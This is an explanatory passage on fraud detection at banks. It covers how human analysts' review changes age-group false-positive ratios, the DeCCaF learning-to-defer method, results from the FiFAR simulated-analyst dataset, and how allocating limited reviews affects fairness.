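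The effect of human review on fairness depends on how often analysts refuse honest people in each group. A group's FPR after review is its FPR for flags multiplied by the share of wrongly flagged people whom the analysts refuse. In the test month, the FPR ratio for flags was 0.42. If analysts refuse 30 percent of the wrongly flagged people in both groups, far fewer honest people are refused, but the ratio stays at 0.42. If they refuse 25 percent of the younger ones and 35 percent of the older ones, the ratio falls to 0.30. To reach 0.8, they would have to clear wrongly flagged older people much more often than younger ones.

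People whom the analysts clear still wait longer for their accounts. A bank should report group FPRs for both flags and refusals.

### Deciding who reviews what

Learning-to-defer methods assign each case to whichever decision-maker, human or machine, is most likely to get it right. An older approach, rejection learning, sends analysts the cases where the model is least certain, regardless of how accurate the analysts are on those cases.

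Many versions need every analyst's opinion on every training case, which no bank has. They also ignore workloads, so an analyst who was better than everyone else would get every case. The 2024 method by Alves and colleagues, called DeCCaF, deals with both problems:

1. Train a model to estimate the probability of fraud in flagged applications.
2. Train another model on past reviews to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about a given application. One opinion per application is enough, because the model learns from the whole team at once and takes the analyst's identity as an input.
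3. For each batch, such as a day's flags, find the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors that keeps every analyst within capacity.

Solving for the whole batch matters. Suppose Ana is 95 percent likely to be right about one case and 90 percent about another, while Ben's chances are 90 and 60 percent, and each has time for one. Assigning cases one by one gives the first to Ana and leaves Ben with the one he finds hard, for 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping them gives 1.80. (Anyone implementing the method from the paper should note that its printed formula minimises the chance of correct decisions, although the text makes clear that it should be maximised.)

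The experiments divided the flagged cases roughly equally among nine simulated analysts and the model. The researchers weighted a missed fraud 17.5 times as heavily as a wrongful refusal, a ratio they derived from the goal of maximising recall at a 5 percent false-positive rate.

| Who decides on flagged applications | Cost per 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody, all refused | 4.79 |
| The model alone | 4.58 |
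| Analysts and model, cases assigned at random | 4.0 |
| A rival method that models each analyst separately | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |

At this flag rate, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment when wrongful refusals were given a fifth of the weight they have in the table. Alves and colleagues left fairness towards applicants to future work, but they warned that the system may be unfair to staff by sending the hardest cases to the best analysts, who then appear to make more mistakes than their colleagues. They suggest assigning each analyst some cases at random to allow a proper comparison.

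These methods rely on past data, so, like the model, they work less well when fraudsters or analysts change. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* proposes switching between assignment policies based on the uncertainty in the system's estimates, because a single policy performs poorly once the data have shifted.

### Fifty simulated analysts

The FiFAR dataset, which Alves and colleagues released in 2023, can also be used to test fairness. It adds to BAF the decisions of 50 simulated analysts, the maximum number of cases each can handle, and which analysts are absent. Some analysts are about as unfair to older people as the model, some are especially likely to refuse honest older applicants, some follow the model's score closely, and some rely on only a few features. The researchers gave all four types similar overall recall and FPRs.

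They compared three ways of assigning cases to analysts across 300 scenarios. In each scenario, the bank automatically refused the 5 percent of applications with the highest scores, sent the next-highest to analysts until they reached capacity, and accepted the rest. One method assigned cases at random. The other two predicted each analyst's errors, with one assigning cases one at a time and the other optimising the assignments for a whole batch.

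Total FPRs differed between scenarios, so the main measure was cost, with one missed fraud counted as 1. The table shows the range of costs across methods and settings for each type of team.

| Team | Cost | FPR ratio by age |
|---|---|---|
| No analysts, model alone | 918 | 0.33 |
| All types mixed | 746–790 | 0.29–0.37 |
| Standard | 731–788 | 0.30–0.35 |
| Rely on few features | 737–770 | 0.28–0.34 |
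| Follow the model closely | 783–905 | 0.34–0.40 |
| Especially unfair to older people | 682–736 | 0.19–0.26 |

Every team lowered the cost, but none came close to an FPR ratio of 0.8. The design made that almost impossible because the bank refused the people with the highest scores before any analyst saw them. A bank that wants review to reduce the age gap has to let analysts see those cases.

The team with the widest fairness gap also had the lowest cost, so a bank that judged its review process by cost alone would have chosen it. Its cost was 682 with the best assignment method, while the lowest for any other team was 731. One possible reason is that fraud is more common in applications made in older people's names, so analysts who are quick to refuse older applicants also stop more fraud. Alves and colleagues suggest that these analysts were easier to predict because a single feature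 dominated their decisions.

How cases were assigned to analysts mattered less than which team reviewed them. In the mixed team, random assignment gave ratios of 0.29 or 0.30, and optimising whole batches gave 0.32 to 0.37. The system had learned that analysts tend to wrongly refuse older applicants more often, so avoiding serious errors happened to help that group. The methods that predicted analysts' errors mostly reduced false positives, but also lowered recall.

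Real analysts may behave like several of these types at once. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, warns that fraud examiners in American federal agencies can rely too heavily on a model's risk score or look for the kinds of fraud they already know. An analyst who expects fraudsters to impersonate older people could do both, adding suspicion based on age to a score that already reflects age. Ugale argues for testing how people use these tools but does not measure how often this happens.

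A bank can test for it by giving analysts old applications whose outcomes are known. If an analyst judged 2,900 of them, with the same age mix as the applications flagged in the test month, the bank could detect a gap of about four percentage points between the shares of honest younger and older applicants the analyst refused.

### Sharing out scarce reviews

When a bank cannot review every flag, its choice of which ones to review affects fairness between groups. Suppose the bank has time to review 2,281 of its 5,491 flags in the test month and automatically refuses the rest. Suppose also that, in both age groups, its analysts clear 70 percent of the honest people they review and wrongly clear 17 percent of the fraudsters.

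| Flags reviewed | FPR, younger | FPR, older | FPR ratio | Frauds wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 2.7% | 6.4% | 0.42 | 39 |
| 86% of older people's, 10% of younger people's | 3.6% | 3.6% | 1.00 | 41 |
| All of older people's, none of younger people's | 3.8% | 2.7% | 0.71 | 42 |

The total number of wrongful refusals is almost the same in all three rows, at about 3,500. Directing reviews towards older people equalises the FPRs and lets through only two or three more frauds. Using thresholds to equalise them, with no reviewers, lets through about 15 more. The legal questions about age still apply, since a younger person with the same score is less likely to get a human review. The result also depends on analysts judging both groups equally well. If they cleared only 35 percent of the honest older people they reviewed, reviewing every flag in that group would still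 leave an older FPR of 5.9 percent, against 3.8 percent for younger people.
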